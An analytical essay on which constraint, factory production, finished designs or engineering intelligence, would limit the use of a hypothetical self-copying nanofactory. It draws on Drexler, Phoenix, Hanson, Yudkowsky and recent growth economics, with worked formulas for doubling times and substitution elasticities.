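# What limits the use of a sudden manufacturing breakthrough: production, design knowledge or intelligence

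## The imagined breakthrough and the three candidate constraints

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things by guiding reactive molecules into place, one after another, under programmed control. Its proponents expect it to lead to the nanofactory, a machine perhaps small enough to stand on a desk, which would use electricity to turn simple chemicals into finished products, including more nanofactories. No such machine exists. People who take the idea seriously have argued since the 1980s about what would happen after somebody built the first one, particularly what would slow its use.

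Suppose a laboratory has one working nanofactory that runs reliably and can copy itself. Three things might limit its use. The first is production, because building enough nanofactories may take a long time. The second is design knowledge, because factories may become plentiful before anyone has finished plans for much worth building with them. The third is intelligence, if enough good engineers, human or artificial, could quickly produce the missing plans. Which constraint matters most would greatly affect how fast the world changes and whether the laboratory's head start is worth anything.

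The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the technology for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), then published a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit, later worked on the step from one tiny device to a whole factory. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) is the most detailed attempt at it from that period. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether a small group could outgrow everyone else. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), Yudkowsky used the nanofactory as the simpler test case before turning to AI. The research organisation Forethought took up a closely related question about automated industry in 2025.

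### Fabricators and nanofactories

Chemists mostly make molecules in bulk by mixing ingredients, setting the temperature and pressure, and letting the molecules react as they collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a tool holds a reactive fragment against a chosen spot, and the mechanical motion makes or breaks the bond. A fabricator is a hypothetical microscopic device that would follow a program to repeat this step until it had built a small part.

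A single fabricator is nearly useless for making anything large enough to hold. Phoenix points out that at a million atoms per second, it would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, which at that speed takes 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or 1.6 billion years.

The nanofactory gets round this by using many fabricators at once. In Phoenix's design, each fabricator builds one block about 200 nanometres wide per production cycle. Small robotic machinery joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, then larger machinery joins eight of those, and the process repeats. Eighteen rounds of doubling take the width from 200 nanometres to about 5 centimetres, and a factory roughly a metre across would deliver eight of these large blocks per cycle. That requires roughly 10¹⁷ fabricators. A solid diamond block 200 nanometres wide holds about 1.4 billion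 atoms, which a fabricator placing a million atoms per second could build in under half an hour. Phoenix expects the full cycle to take hours. He assumes a working fabricator, which is the hard part, and designs everything else around it.

The mature machine in Drexler's own account is more capable. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he describes a programmable factory that, like a 3D printer, builds objects from data files. Its raw materials are molecules containing common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. He thinks such systems could make everything modern industry makes, and more.

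That generality is one reason to treat the nanofactory differently from a better machine tool. It would affect computers, solar cells, medical devices and weapons at about the same time, whereas a better lathe improves only the things people make on lathes. It would still have limits, because it could build only what its programming language can specify, and Drexler expects it to contain many specialised mechanisms for different chemistry. Critics have often attacked a stronger claim than he made. Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading, and that Drexler wrote in the book that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

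The other reason is self-copying. Yudkowsky compares a nanotechnology group with a company that writes better software. However good its software gets, the company still buys its chips and power from other firms, and it can't improve either. A factory that builds its own parts and solar cells depends far less on outside suppliers, so its owners can use each improvement to make the next. Drexler estimates that a nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

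Self-copying could also lower prices. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) cites an estimate that advanced transistors cost ten billion dollars per kilogram, while the silicon in them costs less than two. Nearly all of the money pays for arranging the atoms. If the machinery that arranges them can copy itself from cheap feedstock, the manufacturing part of the markup ought to fall towards zero, but somebody would still have to design the chip.

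### Whether such a machine is possible

Scientists have not agreed on whether molecular manufacturing can work even in principle. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short review from June 2015, covers the main positions. A committee of the US National Academies identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but thought nobody could yet predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that real systems would reach. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, although its criticism seems aimed more at an older picture of free-moving assemblers than at factories. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, disputed the idea with Drexler in print, but they did not settle it. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work only for a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that Drexler's favoured route, from soft, protein-like machines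 to hard, diamond-like ones, would work. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson judges that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, and reserves his criticism for where Drexler goes beyond physical science.

Experiments have recently progressed from a very low base. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa stood tool molecules upright on a surface and brought a flat silicon chip towards them at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each tool carried a pair of carbon atoms, which bonded to a prepared site on the chip and stayed there when the team pulled the chip away. The team placed nine pairs in an X, 18 atoms in all, and also lengthened pairs into four-carbon chains. In a four-step sequence, the steps succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time,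 so the whole sequence should succeed in about 70 per cent of attempts. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) at the same company removed silicon atoms instead. Their first tool gave mixed results and limited them to about five controlled operations in a row. A redesigned tool removed silicon in all 163 test interactions, and they used it to cut an L-shaped pattern of about ten atoms.

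These results demonstrate the basic chemical step, but they are a very long way from a fabricator. One of Phoenix's blocks has over a billion atoms, and Cowie's team approached each site in increments of 50 picometres, taking a new image after every one. Automation may speed this up. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules. The softer route, which folds DNA into chosen shapes, still faces problems of stability and scale, according to Dam's *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (2026).

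A reader who thinks such a machine very unlikely can still ask what would limit its use if one arrived. Much of the reasoning applies to other fast, general ways of making things too, including robot factories. The suddenness of the breakthrough is also an assumption. The specialists GiveWell interviewed thought a close observer of the field was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a jump in dangerous capabilities, unless a secret crash programme produced it.

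### From one machine to products in use

Back in the laboratory, the owners of the first nanofactory have several jobs ahead of them before anyone outside notices a difference.

Using the breakthrough requires production capacity, which means copying the machine and finding the power, cooling and feedstock to run the copies. Copying competes with other production, because a factory isn't making anything for customers while it builds another factory.

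Engineers also need designs, and existing blueprints may be of limited help. According to Works in Progress, a wire one nanometre thick has a trillion times the resistance of a wire one millimetre thick, and an aluminium strut five atoms across would be almost useless, so engineers can't simply shrink the machines they know. They could have the nanofactory build familiar objects at their familiar size, but that would waste most of what makes it interesting. The more ambitious products are complicated. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers working towards a nanofactory, expects a medical robot about a micrometre in size to have tens of thousands of components and many billions of atoms.

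The designs also have to work. Yudkowsky found Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* suitably conservative except about debugging, where Drexler assumes that a broken component fails visibly, at once and without side effects. Yudkowsky compares this with software, where programmers already control every bit in a computer but still need an enormous amount of engineering to make the bits do something useful. Phoenix is more hopeful. He declines to estimate how long the step from fabricator to nanofactory would take, since it includes debugging and redesign, but thinks his design is simple enough that both might go quickly. His optimism seems more plausible for a factory that repeats a few simple parts an enormous number of times than for complicated products, where the software comparison seems the safer guide.

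After testing, the owners can make the product in quantity and put it to use, which involves installing it, training people and often getting permission. They have deployed capability only at this point, when many working products are in use rather than demonstrated in a laboratory. In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order. Engineers return to the design when a test fails, and an early product might be a better computer that speeds up later designs.

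### Capacity, designs and intelligence

Production capacity is the factories, energy and materials available to make things. It is the main constraint when tested designs are waiting for machine time.

Design knowledge is the stock of finished, debugged designs and working methods at a given time. A sketch or a promising simulation doesn't count until someone has made it work. When design knowledge is lacking, the factories stand idle or make more of the same few products.

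Intelligence is the capacity, human or machine, to produce new designs and plans. It adds to the stock of design knowledge, and people often run the two together, because "we wouldn't know what to build" could be a complaint about either. A simple formula separates them. Let D(0) be the number of useful finished designs on the night of the breakthrough, and let r be the number of new ones that engineers finish each month. If r stays constant, then after t months the stock is

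D(t) = D(0) + r × t

Designing products before the machine exists raises D(0), while having more or better engineers raises r. In an invented example, two laboratories have identical nanofactories. The first starts with 500 finished designs and completes two more a month, while the second starts with none and completes twenty a month. The second laboratory has far more intelligence available but needs about 28 months to catch up. The initial stock of designs matters far more than the design rate over the first few weeks, but hardly matters over ten years.

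Yudkowsky's essay contains a similar contrast. He thinks someone who received a future nanofactory together with a library of future designs, including fusion generators and surveillance bacteria, might be able to take over the world. Without the library, he argues, even a group whose machines could copy themselves across the planet would lack the weapons or other means to govern it, and a week's lead might be far too short. The machine is equally good in both cases and the owners may be equally clever, but D(0) differs because only the first owner has the library.

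The rate r is harder to determine because it depends on more than intelligence. If each design needs a six-month physical trial, hiring ten times as many engineers will not produce any finished designs in the first five months. It may allow many more designs to be finished in the sixth month, if the laboratory has enough equipment to test them at the same time.

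## What makes one constraint the binding one

The binding constraint is the one that would change the result most if it were relaxed. Increasing one of the laboratory's inputs at a time, while holding the others fixed, shows which one that is. If ten extra nanofactories wouldn't get a new medical device to hospitals any sooner, production capacity isn't binding for that device, however few factories the laboratory has.

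This relaxation test works only for a specified result. A laboratory that wants one working device next month may have a different binding constraint from one that wants a million in five years, even if their equipment is identical. The answer also depends on what "hold the others where they are" means. Extra engineers help mostly by producing designs, so if the test froze the stock of designs, intelligence would look almost useless. A more sensible reading is that the laboratory gets no outside help with its other inputs, but anything the new engineers produce counts as a result of hiring them.

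### Three objects sent into the past

Yudkowsky ran an informal version of this test in his 2008 essay by imagining advanced technology sent into the past. He started with a modern computer that arrives in 1950 with compiled software tools, but no history of the years since and no written-out science. He guessed that nobody, not even the Soviet Union, could use it to take over the world, because the computing industry relies on chip factories that would not have come with it.

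Next he sent the nanofactory with its library of future designs. If its owner still failed, he added, it would be because the owner was too slow at developing new products or applying the library's designs, not because there were too few factories. Finally he put a single upload, a hypothetical running copy of a human mind, inside a nanofactory. He suggested that the world might then end in about five minutes.

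Yudkowsky adds each item to remove a dependence on other people. The computer is impressive, but its owner can't make more. The nanofactory supplies the manufacturing, the library supplies finished designs, and the upload can produce new ones, so the owner no longer needs outside researchers either. He uses the example to illustrate how unstable a race becomes when one group can do all this for itself, and he does not expect such objects to appear from nowhere.

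The series has gaps as a relaxation test. The nanofactory and the library arrive together, so comparing them with the computer doesn't show which one made the difference, although Yudkowsky's doubts about a nanofactory without the library suggest an answer. He also doesn't say whether the upload has the library. A cleaner version would send back a nanofactory alone, then a nanofactory with the library, then a nanofactory with the upload but no library.

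The cases also assume that the nanofactory can find power and raw materials in its new surroundings, that the designs work the first time, and that the upload can invent things without waiting long for experiments. Five minutes is especially hard to take literally. At ten thousand times human speed, a figure Yudkowsky uses elsewhere in the essay, the upload would do about five weeks of thinking in that time. But if Drexler is right that a nanofactory needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself, it couldn't finish even one copy. One factory might still make something dangerous in five minutes, but with thinking this fast, the owner would mostly be waiting for production.

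World takeover is also a very demanding result. A modern computer in 1950 would not have made that possible, but it might have been enormously valuable to codebreakers, even without a chip factory.

### Steps that follow one another

Some constraints are simply steps that take time. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up, and the same arithmetic works for any project whose steps happen one after another. If one step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

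new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

Even if s is infinite, the project can't become more than 1/(1 − p) times faster.

Take an invented project that lasts ten years, with two years of design, three of testing, four of building and one of approval. Building is the longest step. If a nanofactory makes it 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks, and the project takes

2 + 3 + 0.04 + 1 = 6.04 years

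That is a large saving, but building 100 times faster makes the whole project only 1.66 times faster. Improving the factory further is nearly pointless, because even instant building would save only another two weeks. If design also becomes 100 times faster, the total drops to 4.06 years, about three quarters of which is testing.

Faster design saves 1.98 years whether it comes before or after faster building. That is about a fifth of the project's original ten years, but about a third of the 6.04 years it takes once building is faster.

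In real projects, steps can overlap. If officials can do their year of approval work during testing, speeding them up saves no time. One step can also depend on another. Suppose engineers spend one of the three testing years waiting for prototypes. A factory that builds 100 times faster shortens that wait too, and the project takes 5.05 years instead of 6.04. This seems important for a nanofactory, since making prototypes quickly is one of the first things its owners would use it for.

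### Inputs that work together

Amdahl's law covers the time one project takes. To work out how much a laboratory or an economy can produce in a year, we need to know how far more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Economists often use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. For three inputs it is

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + a₃X₃^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, each X is an input, each a is a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages and σ is 0.5, firms will use about 5 per cent more machines per worker. When σ is close to zero, production works like a recipe, where extra flour is no use without more eggs. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for having none of another.

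Now let the inputs be production capacity C, design knowledge D and intelligence I, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 3 / (1/C + 1/D + 1/I)

If each input starts at 1, output is 1. Doubling capacity raises output to 1.2, and a tenfold increase raises it to 1.43. With unlimited capacity, the term 1/C disappears and output reaches 1.5, so adding factories alone can't raise output by more than half.

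The three inputs also affect one another's value, unlike the years saved in Amdahl's law. With all three at their starting levels, doubling the stock of designs raises output by 20 per cent. With unlimited capacity, the same doubling raises output from 1.5 to 2 (33 per cent), and unlimited designs would raise it to 3. A group that expects a nanofactory soon therefore has more reason to collect designs than one that doesn't.

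The equal weights and the elasticity are invented, and the formula treats designs and intelligence as separate inputs even though intelligence produces designs. The formula fits best over a short period, when intelligence is mainly used to plan production and apply existing designs.

### Weak links and the size of the elasticity

Recent work on the economics of AI relies on the same mathematics. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a large set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Machines can replace people completely within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1, so a shortage in one task holds back everything else. The paper calls the scarce tasks "weak links". In a talk at Stanford's business school, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can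 have only modest effects.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if some group of tasks became infinitely productive overnight and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s at one third and σ at 0.5, this gives the same 1.5 as the three-input example. Other values give very different answers:

| Elasticity σ | Software, 2% of costs | One third of costs | Half of costs |
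|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8 times |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, the gain has no limit. Whether the gain is limited therefore depends on the elasticity, which economists find hard to measure.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They cite a review of many studies that favours 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and two recent papers that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They regard these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms in the data can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. The later versions seem to use a lower value. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects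 of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises a journal article by Jones, says that replacing all cognitive labour, taken as half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 per cent. An elasticity of 0.2 would explain this figure, since the formula then gives 19 per cent.

Computers provide the most persuasive evidence for a low value. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its owners should be collecting a growing share of income. Their share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, because the drop in the price of computing outweighed the increase in its use.

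Other estimates are much less stable. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, discussing a forecast of what happens if the remote workforce grows a thousandfold, gives a 300-fold rise in output for an elasticity of 10 and a rise of 1.5 to 3 times for an elasticity of 0.5. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity between computing power and human researchers in AI research. One statistical specification gave 2.58, which would mean that either can readily replace the other. Another, which measured the computing power in frontier-scale experiments, gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that computing power and researchers can't substitute for each other.

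An elasticity for the whole economy also may not apply to one laboratory. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a 1955 result that firms with an elasticity of 0 can together form an economy with an elasticity of 1, because customers and resources move between firms. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) likewise starts with firms that combine inputs in fixed proportions and, under further assumptions, derives an economy-wide elasticity between 0 and 1. The owners of the first nanofactory would be like a single firm. In the first few weeks, they may be unable to make up for a missing design with any number of machines, even if the wider economy eventually adapts quite well.

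### Hanson's estimate of what free factories are worth

Long before the work on weak links, Hanson (2003) used cost shares to argue that nanofactories might matter less than their supporters thought. *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a message to an online discussion list, put manufacturing at about 15 per cent of the cost of most consumer goods. Only about a third of that pays for physical capital, and the rest pays for labour and design. Free factories would therefore save about 5 per cent of the cost of these goods, and Hanson didn't see why that should have a huge effect on the economy.

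He had made similar calculations before. In Hanson (2000), *Re: No nanotech before AI*, manufacturing is about 17 per cent of the US economy and physical capital receives about 20 per cent of income, so manufacturing capital receives around 3.5 per cent. Making that capital free would be worth about one year of ordinary economic growth. He thought cheap labour in every industry, from AI or uploads, would be a far bigger change. *Re: my take on a nanotech-gift economy* (Hanson, 2000) supposes that manufacturing and the design of manufactured goods both become free. People would still pay for more than 70 per cent of what they pay for now.

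These estimates imply that intelligence ranks well ahead of factories. Labour receives around two thirds of GDP, so an input that replaces labour everywhere applies to a much larger share of the economy than one that replaces factory equipment.

Phoenix (2003) objected on the same list, in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, that Hanson hadn't counted the savings in factory labour, transport, warehousing and handling late deliveries. Makers of parts pay these costs too, so they add up along the supply chain. Hanson answered that he had meant only physical capital. In *Re: Social Implications of Nanotech*, Phoenix (2003) replied that it made little sense to separate savings in capital from the others, because one change would produce them all. For example, a local factory that usually sits idle removes most of the need for shipping.

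Phoenix is right that a nanofactory would save more than the cost of machinery, but this gives his case only limited support. On Hanson's figures, all of manufacturing is 15 per cent of the price. Distribution would add to that, but Phoenix gave no number for it. Hanson also pointed out that factory time is cheap only when factories have spare capacity. Today's plants mostly run near capacity, so their customers have to pay for factory time. Phoenix expected owners to expand during quiet periods until spare capacity was normal, which depends on how quickly the factories can copy themselves.

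His better argument was about new products. He compared the nanofactory with the digital computer, which imitates an analogue computer inefficiently but can also handle symbols and run programs. Similarly, he expected products that only a nanofactory could make, such as spacecraft built from diamond-like material, to take over a large part of the market.

Cost shares at old prices can't measure this. A product that nobody can make has a share of zero, so a calculation from today's shares assigns no value to making it possible. Even for existing goods, the 5 per cent saving holds only if people keep buying the same things in the same amounts. When something becomes 99 per cent cheaper, people usually find new uses for it.

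How much this adds again depends on the elasticity. If the input with a 5 per cent share became unlimited, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a gain of about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3, 5 per cent at 0.5 and 17 per cent at 0.75. For Phoenix's view to hold, the new products would have to replace much of what people now spend on other things. A medical robot that does the work of a hospital could do that, unlike a cheaper chair.

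Computers seem to support Hanson here. They led to countless products that nobody was buying in 1970, yet average US income continued to grow at about 2 per cent a year. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that people now have on their desks about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers are an imperfect comparison for a manufacturing breakthrough, because a computer can't build its own power supply or its successor, and GDP would be a poor measure of a military advantage. Hanson also accepts in *My Critique Of Drexler* that physical law allows nanotechnology to make devices with "vastly improved abilities, efficiencies, and costs", which goes beyond making cheaper versions of present goods.

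Much of the disagreement comes from holding different things fixed. Hanson's 5 per cent is the result of a relaxation test on factories with today's designs, and it is a reasonable estimate of what the owners would gain if they had nothing new to make. Phoenix also allows the designs to change. If he is right about the value of the new products, most of the gain from a nanofactory depends on having designs for them.

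### When time, cost and marginal gain disagree

The ten-year project can show why people who agree on all the facts may still name different constraints. Suppose it costs $100 million, divided as follows, and the managers know how much time an extra million dollars would save at each step. The figures are invented.

| Step | Time | Cost | Time saved by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 years | $60 million | 1 month |
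| Testing | 3 years | $20 million | 2 months |
| Building | 4 years | $15 million | 1 month |
| Approval | 1 year | $5 million | 4 months |

Which constraint is binding depends on whether the aim is to save time, cut the total cost or make the best use of extra money. Building takes longest, design costs most, and an extra million would be best spent on approval, perhaps by hiring people to prepare the paperwork. Free, instant building would save 15 per cent of the money but 40 per cent of the time, so a stage with a small share of the cost can still cause much of the delay. An emergency programme with plenty of money would care far more about saving those four years.

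An input's share of costs indicates how much a small increase in that input would raise output. In a competitive market, firms buy each input until the last unit is worth what it costs, so 1 per cent more of an input with a 5 per cent cost share raises output by about 0.05 per cent. That figure is unreliable for a millionfold increase. Extra factories may be extremely useful at first and eventually useless, and today's price doesn't show when that happens.

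The binding constraint can also change with the result the owner wants. Jones notes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking a single link can do a lot of damage. A similar difference could apply to a manufacturing breakthrough. Building a new transport system requires vehicles, energy, trained staff and permits, but disrupting an existing one may require only one good design.

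Whichever measure is used, relieving one constraint eventually makes another binding. In the three-input example, an owner with unlimited capacity gains nothing from another factory and should spend everything on designs and intelligence. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in US history. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at their actual rate, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept extending them to tasks that had been limiting production.

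People may also look for the next constraint. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern in Jones and Tonetti's model. In practice, whoever removes the worst bottleneck stands to make a lot of money, so research should concentrate there. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots by around 2030 and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. Energy would then be a more likely limit, and people can expand energy supply faster than they can raise more workers.

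Jones and Tonetti's projections depend heavily on how fast weak links disappear. If automation continues as it has across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A low elasticity makes each remaining bottleneck more restrictive, but it doesn't determine how long it lasts.

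The binding constraint on a nanofactory's owners could change within weeks. On the first day they have one machine, and if they also have a few good designs, production almost certainly limits them. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* describes the opposite extreme, where local factories mostly stand idle and design, marketing and regulation make up most of the cost. How fast the owners move from the first situation to the second depends first on the factory's doubling time.

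## How fast a self-copying factory could multiply

People who expect production to stop mattering soon after the breakthrough rely on simple arithmetic. One factory builds a second, the two build two more, and the total keeps doubling. If a doubling takes a time T, the mass of factories after a time t is

M(t) = M(0) × 2^(t/T)

A self-copying factory must double about 30 times to grow a billionfold, from 1 kilogram to a million tonnes. That takes 15 days if it doubles every 12 hours and 30 years if it doubles every year. The starting mass matters much less than the doubling time, because starting with a tonne instead of a kilogram skips only ten of the 30 doublings. Most of the growth comes at the end. With a 12-hour doubling time, the owner has only a thousand tonnes of factories five days before reaching a million.

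A factory's doubling time can be shorter or longer than the time it takes to copy itself. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, considers a copy whose parts each start work as soon as they are finished. The mass then grows as e^(t/τ), where τ is the copying time, and doubles in 69 per cent of τ. He thinks it will usually be simpler to complete each copy before switching it on. Faulty copies lengthen the doubling time. If half of the new factories don't work, the number of working factories grows by half in each round and doubles in 1.7 rounds.

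When a factory can double quickly, its owner gives up little by delaying production to copy it. Suppose the owner wants as many products as possible by a fixed date, and the factory makes a kilogram of product as quickly as a kilogram of new factory. If the doubling time is T, the best plan is to only copy the factory until T/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times, before the deadline, and then only make products. The switch comes about 17 hours before the deadline if T is 12 hours, and about 17 months before if T is a year.

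Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, imagines a household machine that makes 1 kilogram of goods an hour and runs half the time. It would produce about 4,400 kilograms a year, which he thinks would probably meet all the reasonable needs of a family of four in a rich country. Eight billion people would then need two billion machines, and one machine becomes two billion in 31 doublings. Freitas spreads the introduction over 20 years rather than a few weeks. He assumes that manufacturers would stop their customers from building nanofactories with nanofactories, since customers who could do that wouldn't buy a second one.

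### The first forty days of Phoenix's factory

Estimating the doubling time requires an actual design, such as Phoenix's. A single fabricator is nearly useless, so most of his design is about getting an enormous number of them to work together.

The basic unit is a box about 16 micrometres wide. Two of its inner walls hold 8,192 working fabricators, and a third holds a small computer. The box also has 4,930 spare fabricators to replace any that radiation damages. Cranes inside the box join the fabricators' 200-nanometre blocks into two larger blocks, each 3.2 micrometres wide, and bigger machinery collects them. The factory needs 19 sizes of assembly stage to build up to a cube 10.5 centimetres wide, but most do the same job at different scales, so engineers can reuse much of the design. It would weigh about 9.4 kilograms and make 4 kilograms of product per cycle.

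Phoenix expects the joining to take only seconds, so a cycle lasts about as long as one fabricator needs to build one block. He bases his estimate of that time on a hypothetical device by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle that would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Merkle's device was slow because it received its instructions as pressure pulses through a liquid, and its internal machinery could run about ten times faster. That gives a cycle of roughly three hours, or 130,000 atoms a second for each fabricator. Phoenix calls the figure "plausible, though not defensible", since nobody has designed the fabricator in enough detail for a better estimate.

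A factory that weighs 9.4 kilograms and makes 4 kilograms per cycle needs two or three cycles to produce its own mass. Phoenix adds another cycle to replace blocks damaged by radiation. His detailed calculation therefore gives three or four cycles to make a duplicate, or 9 to 12 hours, although his paper's overview gives "as little as fifteen hours". The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the fabricator. Fifteen hours is the safer figure, and if the number of factories doubled that often, one would become two billion in just over 19 days.

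The owners must first get to a full-sized factory, and a laboratory that has just made its first fabricator has a machine too small to see. Phoenix would have each device build one with twice its capacity:

| Stage | Doublings | Production cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One fabricator to a sheet of 4,096 | 12 | 24 |
| The sheet builds the first complete box | – | 3 |
| One box to a full factory of 18 trillion boxes | 44 | at least 220 |

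This adds up to about 250 cycles, and Phoenix allows for up to 300. At three hours each, 300 cycles take a little under 40 days.

The estimate applies only if every design works the first time, as Phoenix says. The sequence involves nearly 60 different devices. If each one needed a week of debugging, the 40 days would become more than a year, and nearly all of that time would be spent on debugging. Phoenix expects most of the devices to need little new engineering, because each is similar to the one before it but twice the size. This seems reasonable for the later steps but less convincing for the first dozen or so, where engineers would be making a sheet of fabricators work together for the first time and would also have to add a computer and spare parts.

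### Faster machines on paper

Drexler's 1992 design is quicker. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would make about 1 kilogram of product an hour from a solution of small organic molecules. The system would weigh about 1 kilogram, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own parts.

| Design | Own mass | Output | Time to make its own mass |
|---|---|---|---|
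| Drexler, 1992 | about 1 kg | 1 kg an hour | 1 hour |
| Phoenix, 2003 | 9.4 kg | 4 kg in 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Freitas, 2006 | 10 kg | 1 kg an hour | 10 hours |

Most of Drexler's advantage comes from what he calls mills. A mill works like an assembly line, with each station repeating a single chemical step as parts pass by on a belt. Phoenix's fabricator is more like a robot arm that moves to a new position for every atom or small group of atoms. Mills should be faster and waste less energy, but each station can do only one step. Phoenix left them out because nobody had counted how many kinds of station a factory would need to make all its own parts, including the stations. His slower machine is more plausible as a first model.

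The boldest estimate is that mature nanotechnology could replace every building, road, vehicle and factory in the United States in a week. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who writes about nanotechnology, and Freitas reached it independently, according to Works in Progress, which cites one of Hall's books. The magazine values this capital stock at about $80 trillion, so producing that much every week would amount to roughly $4 quadrillion a year, about 160 times US GDP. The estimate assumes a mature technology with many machines already in place, so it shows how large production could become if the doubling continues, not what the owner of one nanofactory could do in the first week.

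### The equipment around the factory

An engineer writing online as selenite0 (2004) thought Phoenix's basic design could work, but did not think the factory could multiply anywhere near this fast. His main objection was that a nanofactory is useless without equipment to supply electricity, remove heat and protect it from vibration, and somebody has to make that equipment again for each new factory.

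Phoenix answered that his factory would draw about 200 kilowatts and would not run from a household socket. He had suggested solar collectors because thousands of factories would need a new source of power. The coolant would circulate through a large cooling plant, whose mass he had not calculated. He said vibration would not disrupt the chemistry, because the smallest tools vibrate billions of times a second and would not respond to ordinary sound.

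This made selenite0 more confident of his objection. He had been trying to work out the minimum equipment the factory would need, and had assumed that it would use the existing grid. A dedicated 200-kilowatt supply and a cooler that could keep everything at freezing point in any weather would be heavier and more complicated than he had imagined, so copying the nanofactory itself would probably take only a small part of the total time. On vibration, he replied that the assembly machinery comes in many sizes, so almost any disturbance would have a frequency close to the natural frequency of some part of it.

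They also disagreed about final assembly. Phoenix's paper allows a few seconds for moving blocks through all 19 stages. selenite0 first assumed one crane per tube. Phoenix objected that this would cripple the design, and that a crane could wait at every inlet so that all of them could move at once. selenite0 recalculated with that change and still got 23 minutes. Even if he is right, this adds only about 13 per cent to a three-hour cycle, though it would matter more for a machine as fast as Drexler's.

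Reliability is harder to settle. Phoenix thought mechanical failures would be extremely unlikely or the result of design mistakes that engineers could correct. selenite0 expected contaminated feedstock, stray reactive molecules and fragments from experimental products to cause problems however well the factory was designed. The spare fabricators would help with failures inside one of the small boxes, but Phoenix's design has no spares at the larger assembly stages, where a jam could stop the whole factory.

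The objection about support equipment can be put in numbers. If each new factory needs support equipment that the old factories also have to make, the time for a complete copy is at least

T = (mass of factory + mass of support equipment) / output per hour

Solar power gives a rough idea of the second term. Phoenix assumes desert sunlight and 50 per cent conversion, which yields about 96 watts per square metre on average, so a factory would need around 2,100 square metres of collectors. In his 2006 paper, Freitas allows for clouds and the angle of the sun and gets only 12.5 watts per square metre, which would require 16,000 square metres. He also calculates that a diamond sheet 17 micrometres thick, which weighs about 60 grams per square metre, could withstand a gust of 100 miles an hour. If the collectors were that thick, those for one 9.4-kilogram factory would weigh about 125 kilograms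 under Phoenix's assumptions, or 950 kilograms under Freitas's.

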